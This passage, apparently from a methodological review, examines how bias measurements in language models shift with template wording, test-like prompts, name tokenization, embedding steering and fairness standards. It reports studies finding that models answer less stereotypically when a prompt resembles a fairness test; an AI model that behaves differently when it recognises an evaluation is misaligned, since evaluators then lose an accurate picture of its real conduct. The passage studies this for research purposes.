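The last term is an interaction, like the one between race and gender, but one of its factors is the wording. If this interaction is large, a test with a single context gives a precise result that may apply only to that context. Magee and colleagues found this effect when "Once upon a time" moved "man" from the lowest-scoring gender term to the highest.

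### Small edits to a template

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured this effect in RoBERTa, now an old model. They edited templates from earlier bias tests by hand, for example by changing the tense or adding a few words. "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then used a significance test to classify each template as giving higher sentiment scores for male words, higher scores for female words, or no significant difference.

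Thirteen of the 40 edited sentiment templates fell into a different category from the original. This count overstates the instability, because a tiny change in the gap can push a p-value across the significance threshold. Twelve of the 13 moved between "higher for male words" and "no significant difference", and only one reversed direction.

The reversal was clearer in another task, where the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. "An accountant bought a car" doesn't establish whether a woman bought a car, so the correct answer is "neutral". With active sentences like this one, the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones. With passive sentences ("a car was bought by an accountant"), it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for female words.

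Seshadri and colleagues also counted how many personality traits the model associated more with male words than with female ones:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Each column varies by 60 points or more depending on the wording, so a researcher could conclude almost anything about which gender the model associates with these traits. The wording mostly changed how readily the model linked male words with any trait, good or bad. The difference between the columns, which measures whether men get the better traits, stays between −4 and +3 points. It is much less sensitive to wording than either column alone, even though it comes from the same data.

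### Separating wording from ordinary noise

Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the new words may not be what caused a change after rewording. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) checked for this in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, 60 of them about combined groups. They worded the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?"

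Across the five questions, the answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Because more attempts give an answer more chances to change, the researchers compared three different wordings with three identical calls on 320 combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical calls, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was present even when the wording stayed the same.

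The difference of about 4 percentage points is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if every combination is treated as independent. When Gan and colleagues grouped the results by model, the interval was −0.5 to 9.0 points, which includes zero. Wording had an effect across these eight models overall, but that is too few models to show that it would have one in language models generally.

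A model's total score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five questions. Part of this variation may come from a general tendency to say "yes" more often to some questions, which comparing matched pairs would cancel out.

The ranking of the models was steadier. With each of four of the five questions, at most one of the 28 pairs of models was ordered differently than in the overall ranking. With the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", four pairs were. Changing the format of the task affected the ranking more. When the researchers presented the same stereotypes in the style of four existing benchmarks, nine pairs swapped places at least once.

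Repeating each call and taking the most common answer reduces noise but doesn't remove the effect of wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges compared answers to ten questions, 20 times each, under two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, though verdicts that were close to a tie could have flipped by chance.

### Prompts that resemble a bias test

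Some wordings make it more obvious that the prompt is a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied this with a two-by-two design. A prompt either mentioned gender or didn't, and either gave an instruction or didn't. For example, one version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by a physical attribute such as long hair. Another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun", and two more turned these into questions. The researchers then compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

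shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and "she" stays at 0.3, the shift is 0.3. A shift of 1 would mean the two versions had no pronouns in common.

For most of the six models, the average shift was about 0.5, meaning that about half of the probability moved. Gao and Kreiss interpret this as a different pronoun in about half of the cases, but the probability could shift this much without the most likely pronoun changing that often. In the versions that looked more like a test, "he" became less likely and "they" more likely.

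This fits the idea that models have learned to avoid assuming someone's gender when a prompt resembles a fairness test, but the prompts differ in other ways too. Asking for a pronoun is a different task from asking for a word. In the published multiple-choice prompts, the version that doesn't mention gender offers "He" and "She", while the version that mentions it offers "He" and "They", which alone could make "they" more likely.

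The researchers' second experiment isolates the effect of the wording better. They added "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt in an earlier benchmark of questions about whether women or men prefer something. In one part of the benchmark, the bias scores of four Flan-T5 models fell from between 0.40 and 0.85 to between −0.10 and 0.24, and one score changed sign. The answers also became less varied, so some of the drop may come from models repeating one answer whatever the question.

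Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, made the group less obvious. They gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas involving four people. One version stated each person's gender and race, another provided a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out, and a third, the baseline, gave no identities. With the puzzle, models were 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch from an option that helped the person to one that harmed them. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points.

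Misunderstanding the puzzle can't explain much of this, because nearly all the models identified the people correctly more than 93% of the time. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models are fairer when the label signals a fairness test. But the results became less favourable for every gender and racial group, including men and White people. This is better evidence of models becoming harsher towards everyone than of them treating groups less equally. Solving a puzzle first could also change a decision for reasons unrelated to identity.

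### Judging people one at a time or side by side

Asking a model about one person at a time can produce a very different result from asking it to choose between two. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted several benchmarks into both formats. In their example, a school needs a maths teacher, and the model either answers "Should the school hire Mary?" and the same question about James, or chooses between them.

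The gap was usually much larger when the model had to choose between two people than when it judged each person separately. On one set of favourable scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman about 88% of the time, a gap of 0.77 in favour of women. When it judged each person separately, the gap was close to zero. The two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

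Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the choice format as exposing hidden bias, but part of the gap between the choice format and separate questions could have a simpler explanation. If a model would answer "yes" for both candidates but slightly favors Mary, separate questions show no difference, while a forced choice can produce Mary every time. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the system will assess applicants individually or pick a winner.

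Written reasoning also increased the gap in the choice format. Llama's gap was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.24 without it. Apsel and Jones found the opposite for GPT and Claude on word-association tests, so the effect of reasoning on bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

### Turning a rating scale upside down

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested models that output probabilities for a list of labels instead of writing text. They gave two commercial models the coordinates of 500 places and asked them to rate the residents' average intelligence from 0.0 to 9.9. The researchers used infant mortality to indicate poverty, so a negative correlation means lower ratings for poorer places. They then reversed the scale so that 0.0 was the highest rating:

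| | Original scale | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, refusals | 10% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna, correlation | −0.48 | −0.49 |
| Jev-1.14, refusals | 0% | 0% |
| Jev-1.14, correlation | −0.75 | −0.76 |

When the prompt gave coordinates, the reversal barely changed either correlation, but GPT-6 Luna refused far more often. The same reversal removed almost all of GPT-6 Luna's bias when the prompt gave place names instead, moving its correlation from −0.62 to −0.01.

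The refusals also affect the study's overall bias score:

bias score = correlation × average deviation of the ratings × (share answered)²

With coordinates, the published figures for GPT-6 Luna give a score of −0.48 × 0.10 × 0.90² = −0.039 on the original scale and −0.49 × 0.14 × 0.39² = −0.010 on the reversed one. The correlation is almost the same and the ratings are more spread out, but the score shrinks by about three quarters because the model mostly stops answering. A researcher who looked only at this score would wrongly conclude that the model had become less biased.

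### Differences between the group terms themselves

Rewording the context doesn't remove every unwanted difference between two group terms, because some differences, such as how common each term is, don't depend on the context. In Wilson and Caliskan's study of résumé searches, the advantage for White names reversed once the names were equally frequent.

Names also differ in how many tokens they take up. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example that a model may store "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei examined 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. Differences by race and by gender remained after adjusting for frequency and length. A test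 that compares Black women's names with White men's therefore compares the two groups that differ most in how often their names are a single token.

The number of tokens in a name may affect how a model treats it. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled it when the question contained a particular name. These patterns distinguished Black women's names from White women's perfectly, even when all the names were single tokens. They also distinguished single-token names from longer ones within the same group. The results were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, and they show that the models treated the names differently, but not which names benefited.

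Nayeem and Rafiei found related differences inside newer models. They matched 200 pairs of names from the same race-gender groups on frequency, length and other properties, where one name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. Single-token and multi-token names differed in how strongly the models' internal layers favoured words such as "excellent" in a fellowship application. The researchers don't attribute this to token count alone, because they couldn't measure how often each name appeared in the training data.

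Matching names on frequency and token count would make a test better controlled, but if few Black women's names are single tokens, a test restricted to single-token names leaves out most of the names it is meant to represent. The matching also has to be redone for each model. An and Rudinger point out, for example, that "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2.

Word order is easier to balance. Trying every order of twelve attributes is impractical, but twelve orders are enough to put each attribute in every position once. The orders can also be chosen so that each attribute directly follows every other one exactly once. For the twelve-attribute test, this would take 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 sentences. In a choice between two people, the order of the options matters too. When Wongso and colleagues offered GPT-6 Luna four nearly identical texts, it chose the first one 97% of the time. Marcuzzi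 and colleagues ran every choice in both orders, which prevents a preference for the first option from favouring one group on average.

Markedness is the hardest difference to remove. Linguists call a word marked when it states something unusual, while the unmarked case is usually left unstated. Because people seldom write "a white person" or "a cisgender person", either phrase suggests that race or gender identity is the topic. Replacing "white" with "black" changes the race named, but both versions draw attention to race.

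Adding a version with no group term helps to separate the effect of naming any group from the effect of which group is named. In the moral dilemmas used by Shafiei and colleagues, stating people's gender and race shifted decisions in favour of White people by a net 2.8 percentage points and Black people by 1.9, compared with the version that gave no identities. The two groups differ by only 0.9 points, so most of the shift seems to come from stating an identity at all. Comparing only "white" with "black" would not have revealed this. The version without a label isn't perfectly neutral, since a model may assume that the person is white.

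### A gap in one template that disappears on average

Suppose a researcher asks a model to score the same applications under White women's and Black women's names, using five equivalent instructions. These are invented averages out of 100:

| Instruction | White women | Black women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate this applicant | 78 | 72 | +6 |
| How suitable is this applicant? | 74 | 77 | −3 |
| Score this application | 75 | 74 | +1 |
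| How strong is this candidate? | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| Give this applicant a mark | 76 | 76 | 0 |

Suppose also that there are enough applications for each gap to have a standard error of 1 point. The average gap is zero, but a researcher who used only the first instruction would find a clear gap of 6 points in favour of White women, and one who used only the fourth would find a clear gap in favour of Black women.

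The uncertainty of that average depends on what it is supposed to describe. If the question is only about these five instructions, the standard error is 1 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.45 points. If they stand for all the instructions that someone might reasonably write, the researcher should treat the context as a random effect, as Guo and Caliskan did when they pooled thousands of sentences. The standard error then has to include the variation between instructions:

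standard error = √[(τ² + σ²) ÷ K]

K is the number of instructions, σ² is the variance from noise within each instruction (1² = 1), and τ² is the variance of the true gaps across instructions. The five observed gaps have a variance of 15.5, so τ² is about 15.5 − 1 = 14.5. The standard error is √(15.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.8 points, about four times the first figure. With only five instructions, the 95% interval runs from about −4.9 to +4.9, so an average gap of several points is still possible.

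Collecting more applications hardly helps, because even with no noise within each instruction, the standard error would be √(14.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.7. Using 20 instructions instead of five would reduce it to about 0.9. The same approach works for an interaction between race and gender, by calculating the difference of differences for each instruction and then averaging the results.

A Black woman whose employer uses the first instruction would still lose 6 points even if the average were zero. If a system always uses the same prompt, that is the prompt to test.

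### Choosing and reporting contexts

Spreading the same number of responses over more contexts usually gives better support for more general claims, with little extra work. Gan and colleagues tested this by resampling 200 responses per model from a much larger set and comparing the resulting score with the score for the whole set. The average error was 10.6 percentage points with one template and 1.9 with 200 random combinations of template and statement. Balancing the sample across 18 conditions reduced the error only slightly more, to 1.8.

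These figures overstate the benefit for simple rewording, because the 18 conditions also varied the task, the tone and the model's role. The researchers also gave every condition equal weight, which may not match how people use the models. Random sampling can't correct for important contexts that are missing from the set.

Repeated identical calls show how much of the variation is noise. The neutral paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend show how much any harmless edit changes the answers, but neither method makes a narrow set of contexts more representative.

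A specification curve shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher lists every reasonable combination of choices, runs the test with each, and plots the results from smallest to largest. For example, Marcuzzi and colleagues combined three versions each of the opening, the instructions and the closing line with two layouts to make 54 prompts. Keita and colleagues checked their results with 48 specifications. If nearly all the results have the same sign, the wording of one prompt can't be responsible. But the combinations aren't independent, so agreement in 50 out of 54 results doesn't mean a 93% chance that the finding is true, and a flaw that all the combinations share would affect the whole curve.

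Gao and Kreiss suggest making prompts less like tests by borrowing methods from psychology, such as adding unrelated filler questions to make the purpose less obvious. They also recommend varying the prompts and avoiding heavy instructions. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and these changes address that possibility in a way that averaging over 54 equally artificial prompts would not. However, researchers lose some control with realistic prompts, because a realistic application may reveal a person's race through a name or a student society, which also signals other things.

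## Whether a measured difference predicts unfair treatment

A difference that survives dozens of rewordings is still only a difference in a score. Suppose a model's embedding of "person" is less pleasant after "Muslim" than after "Christian". To conclude that the model treats Muslims worse, one has to make four further assumptions:

1. The lower score reflects an attitude towards the group and not just the meaning of the word.
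2. Models with less pleasant embeddings for a group also behave worse towards it.
3. A prompt that names the group is a good stand-in for the way people really use the model.
4. A fair model would give both groups the same score.

### Unpleasant words and disliked groups

"Destitute", "stupid" and "ignorant" have unpleasant meanings, so if "person" scores lower after them, the model may simply have learned what the words mean.

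Another problem is that a few of the seed words Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used overlap in meaning with the attributes in the test. "Poverty" is one of the unpleasant seed words, and "destitute" means extremely poor. "Diploma" is one of the pleasant ones, and educated people tend to have diplomas. The direction may therefore partly separate wealth and schooling from the lack of them. It's unclear how much this matters, but retraining the classifier without those two seed words would be an easy way to find out.

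Loaded words account for much of what the test measured. By the d²/4 rule, the word pairs for intelligence, education and social class account for about 59% of the variation in GPT-Neo's scores. Sexual orientation accounts for about 10%, and race, religion, sex and gender identity together account for less than 3%.

The objection about word meaning doesn't apply to "Christian" and "Muslim", because neither word is pleasant or unpleasant by definition. A consistent gap between them would most likely come from the words that tend to appear near them in the training text. A model that predicts unpleasant words near "Muslim" has learned something about how people write about Muslims, and that matters even if "attitude" is the wrong name for it.

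A lower score for Muslims may still not reflect dislike, since reports of attacks on Muslims could lower the score as much as text that attacks them. The gap for religion also varies in direction across the five models, so there is no common pattern to explain yet. Sexual orientation is a better example because all five models scored "heterosexual" higher than "homosexual", although "homosexual" sounds more clinical than "gay".

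A researcher could separate the effect of a word from the effect of the group it names by changing the noun. If "black" lowers the score of "table" as much as that of "person", the word's colour meaning is probably responsible for the drop. For "destitute", a better check would be to try milder terms for the same people, such as "low-income". A gap that persists across several terms for one group is much better evidence of an attitude towards the group than a gap found with only one term.

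### Adjusting the embeddings and watching the behaviour

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues write that bias in generated text can be traced to the embeddings, but they measured only the embeddings and left testing the link to future work. Most direct tests use static embeddings, which take little enough compute to train many times.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) scored embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test and used them to build several systems. One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The researchers then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training text, such as ones that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or by moving the finished word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change,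 they measured everything again. If the association score predicts behaviour, the gap in a system's performance between groups should rise and fall with the score.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that association scores mostly did not predict unfair treatment. On the pronoun task, there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, one measure of the gap between groups rose with the association score when the researchers moved the word vectors, but fell as the score rose when they changed the training text. For gender in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. They advise against using the association test to judge whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked.

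Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two sides of this comparison measured different biases. One of the association tests asked whether male words are closer to mathematics and female words to the arts, while the pronoun task, WinoBias, is about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao took their word lists from the behavioural datasets instead and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the association score and the gap in behaviour:

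| Behaviour | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and jobs | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender and race | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made a large difference for pronouns and hardly any for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the behaviour depends on more than the embeddings of a few words. Even on the pronoun task, when the association score was zero, the system's F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

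The strong correlations are also less surprising than they look, because Katô and Miyao adjusted the embeddings using an expanded version of the matched lists. They showed that moving job words closer to "he" or "she" changes how a system links jobs with those pronouns, which is close to measuring the same thing twice. This gives little reason to expect a pleasantness score to predict salary recommendations.

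*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the data in language models. In earlier work, an internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with behaviour, but both were measured on the same dataset. When the paper computed the internal measure on a different dataset, r² fell to 0.025, so the measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. The twelve-attribute test has the same weakness, since a string of twelve adjectives is very different from a job application.

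### Why bias and fairness can come apart

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there was never a strong reason to expect the two to correlate. They define fairness as a model working equally well for users from different groups. In their thought experiment, northerners complain about easterners, easterners about westerners, westerners about southerners, and southerners about northerners. A model trained on their writing to recognise negative text will associate all four group names with negative feeling.

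Now suppose a researcher removes the negative association from "northern". The change harms southerners, because the model no longer recognises their complaints, and it doesn't help the model understand northerners, who don't use the word in this example.

The example relies on people writing about other groups more than their own. Cabello and colleagues cite several cases of this, including a finding that children talk about college on Twitter more than people of college age do. But the argument concerns the people who write the text. When the text describes a person, such as a job applicant, an unpleasant association with the name of that person's group could matter directly.

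Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 models, mostly relatives of BERT. Three measures scored how strongly each model associated jobs with "he" or "she". A separate test had the models fill gaps in sentences and checked whether their choices matched men's answers better than women's. The paper concludes that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but it gives only the sign of each correlation. A new calculation from the published scores gives six correlations, of which five are between −0.15 and 0.19 and one is 0.61. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The 0.61 correlation could also be due to chance, since it is the only significant result of the six.

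### Results from newer models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* describes the evidence on newer models as mixed. According to its 2025 summary, correlations tend to be weak when developers train a model further for a task and stronger when they only prompt it.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report the strongest correlations in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral sentences containing two jobs and either a male or a female pronoun. For each of 40 jobs, they calculated how much more often the model linked it with the male pronoun, once using next-token predictions and once using multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. On BBQ questions, the correlations were lower for some groups, falling as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

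Sivakumar and colleagues call the first set of scores "intrinsic", but these scores come from the model's predictions, not its embeddings. The study therefore shows that stereotypes about jobs carry over from one way of asking to another. The amount of bias can still change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap between pronouns fell from 22% to 10% with a multiple-choice prompt, although the jobs still leaned toward much the same pronouns.

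Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether what a model associates with a name affects its decisions. Eight recent models had to divide 100 points between universities or schools of different status for a person with a given Chilean surname. They then scored otherwise identical applications for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The table compares surnames typical of the elite with common ones:

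| Model | Extra points for high status | Difference in decision score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | −0.01 | −0.35 to 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.05 | −0.38 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −1.37 | −4.06 to 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is compatible with almost any relationship. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini had the strongest association, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions.

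The applications contained four kinds of relevant evidence, which limited how much a surname could matter. Removing the explicit weights for that evidence didn't produce a significant difference either, after correction for multiple tests. An employer's prompt may contain much less information, though. A planned repeat in English didn't happen because the project exceeded its $6.75 budget. The study also measured associations through the models' answers to questions about them, so it didn't test embeddings directly.

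### Equal mortgage decisions with unequal embeddings

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically White or typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Yet the average difference between the paired applications' embeddings grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last layer.

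To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann amplified it:

new embedding = original embedding + α × average difference

Pushing the embeddings of 32 approved White applicants in the direction of Black names, with α = 40 in some of the middle layers, turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing the embeddings of rejected Black applicants in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, the method most affected approved Black applicants, and in Llama 3.1 it didn't reliably change decisions.

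Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's decisions isn't enough, because someone could exploit the hidden difference. That is a reasonable security concern, but it doesn't mean that the model treats Black applicants worse. An α of 40 adds forty times the average difference between the names. In the original test, where the difference had its natural size, swapping the names changed 22 of 1,500 decisions and favoured neither group.

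Their control experiment is also weaker than it looks. They repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same race and found a much smaller effect. But the embeddings of those names differed less, so multiplying the difference by the same α would produce a smaller shift. A large enough shift in many other directions might also turn approvals into denials.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) added a valence direction while a model processed text about one of two made-up "zones", then switched it off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven open models, adding more positive valence made the model more likely to choose that zone, even when the text was identical. Random directions of equal length had much smaller effects. So valence inside a model can influence a later choice. However, the study didn't involve social groups, and a single group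 term may shift valence far less than adding the direction did.

### Stories in which nobody names a group

A substitution test has to state the group or signal it, for example with a name, but many requests to a chatbot do neither. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues asked for stories about Americans without specifying anyone's race, gender or sexual orientation. One prompt was for a story about a student who excels in science class. They collected 500,000 stories from five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, which are now old.

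The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and similar references, and race from the characters' names. If 60% of people with a certain name are White and 30% are Black, a character with that name counts as 0.6 of a White character and 0.3 of a Black one. They then compared the totals with the population:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

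White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and the subject. In stories about work, the median ratio was 1.34 for White characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern or North African characters. The overall ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10.

Other prompts involved one powerful character and one dependent one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling classmate. For these, Shieh and colleagues calculated:

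subordination ratio = group's share of dependent roles ÷ group's share of powerful roles

Asian women had a median ratio of 3.75 in stories about work, so their share of the dependent roles was almost four times their share of the powerful ones. In stories about school the ratio was 0.45, meaning they were more often the star student. White men had the advantage at work (0.69) and White women at school (0.25).

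Swapping group terms can't reveal whether a model leaves a group out, because the researcher puts each group in the same number of prompts. A model could write equally good stories about Black women and white men on request and still almost never make the main character a Black woman when the prompt doesn't specify race or gender.

With open-ended prompts, the researcher doesn't choose the names, so it's hard to tell what race a character is supposed to be. A Black character whose name is mostly held by White people would count as mostly White. The subordination ratio can also be large when a group is rare in both roles. A ratio of 3.75 could mean 15% against 4%, or 1.5% against 0.4%. And because only the prompt is held fixed, testing how the model would treat two equally qualified people still requires a matched pair.

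### Whether equal scores are the right goal

Calling a difference in behaviour unfair requires a standard, even when the difference is real and was found under realistic conditions. Katô and Miyao state the simplest one, that a system is biased if it behaves differently to different people. Sivakumar and colleagues appeal to the "We're All Equal" view, which treats a skew between groups as a sign of structural bias that needs correcting.

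The case for invariance is strongest when two applications are the same in every relevant respect, because rejecting only one of them penalises a person for a name. Average differences between groups don't justify the rejection, since the decision is about an individual whose qualifications are already in the application. Invariance is also a practical standard, because people can check that two answers match without first agreeing on which answer is right.

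But some requests call for different answers. A Christian and a Muslim who ask for help planning a religious fast need different advice, so an identical reply would serve at least one of them badly. Cabello and colleagues give a harder example, affirmative action, where an institution accepts a more biased process to reach a fairer result. They acknowledge that this is heavily disputed. Under the standard of invariance, affirmative action is discrimination, and so are the advantages that several recent hiring audits found for Black and female candidates. Someone who thinks these advantages make up for disadvantages elsewhere would disagree, and no measurement of the model can settle that disagreement.

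Invariance also permits very unequal results. If 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified and 20 of 100 from another, a model that accepts exactly the qualified ones will pass every matched-pair test while accepting 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Whether that is fair depends partly on why fewer people in the second group are qualified, which the applications don't show.

Researchers who test stories and other generated text must also choose whether the text should represent groups equally or realistically. If 90% of nurses were women, a model whose fictional nurses were 90% female would match the profession but fail a test that requires jobs to be equally linked with men and women. A model whose fictional nurses were 50% female would pass that test but not match the profession. Shieh and colleagues use a ratio that compares characters with the whole population rather than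 the profession, so by their measure, stories in which 90% of nurses were female would have too many women.

Equal scores make least sense as a requirement for embeddings. A model that gave "person" the same embedding after "Christian" and "Muslim" couldn't predict which holidays the person probably celebrates. Requiring only equal pleasantness is also a problem, because a model that represents "destitute" and "affluent" as equally pleasant represents the meaning of at least one of them wrongly. Even for neutral terms, the main reason to want equal pleasantness is that unequal pleasantness might lead to worse treatment, which has to be tested separately.

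Invariance, meaning the same output whichever group word is used, seems the right default for decisions about people who are alike in every relevant respect, and anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. It's a poor default for advice, where the person's group is often relevant.

These are the main claims that people might draw from a measured difference, with the evidence each would need:

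| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Person" is less pleasant after one group term than another in this model | A difference in projections, from a valence direction that works at that layer and in that kind of sentence |
| The difference reflects the group and not the word | The same result with several terms for the group, and with seed words that don't overlap in meaning with the terms |
| Race and gender combine to produce an extra penalty | Scores for all four groups on one scale, and a difference of differences that holds up in new contexts |
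| The internal score predicts which models discriminate | Both measures on many models, for the same groups and the same kind of bias |
| The internal difference causes unequal decisions | A change in decisions when a researcher removes the difference at its natural size, compared with an equally large change in other directions |
| A hiring system treats equally qualified people unequally | Matched applications in the system's own prompt, with neutral rewordings and repeated calls for comparison |
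| A model leaves a group out or gives it lesser roles | Many responses to ordinary requests that don't mention the group |
| The unequal treatment is unfair | A reasoned judgement about whether the group is relevant to the task and who is worse off as a result |
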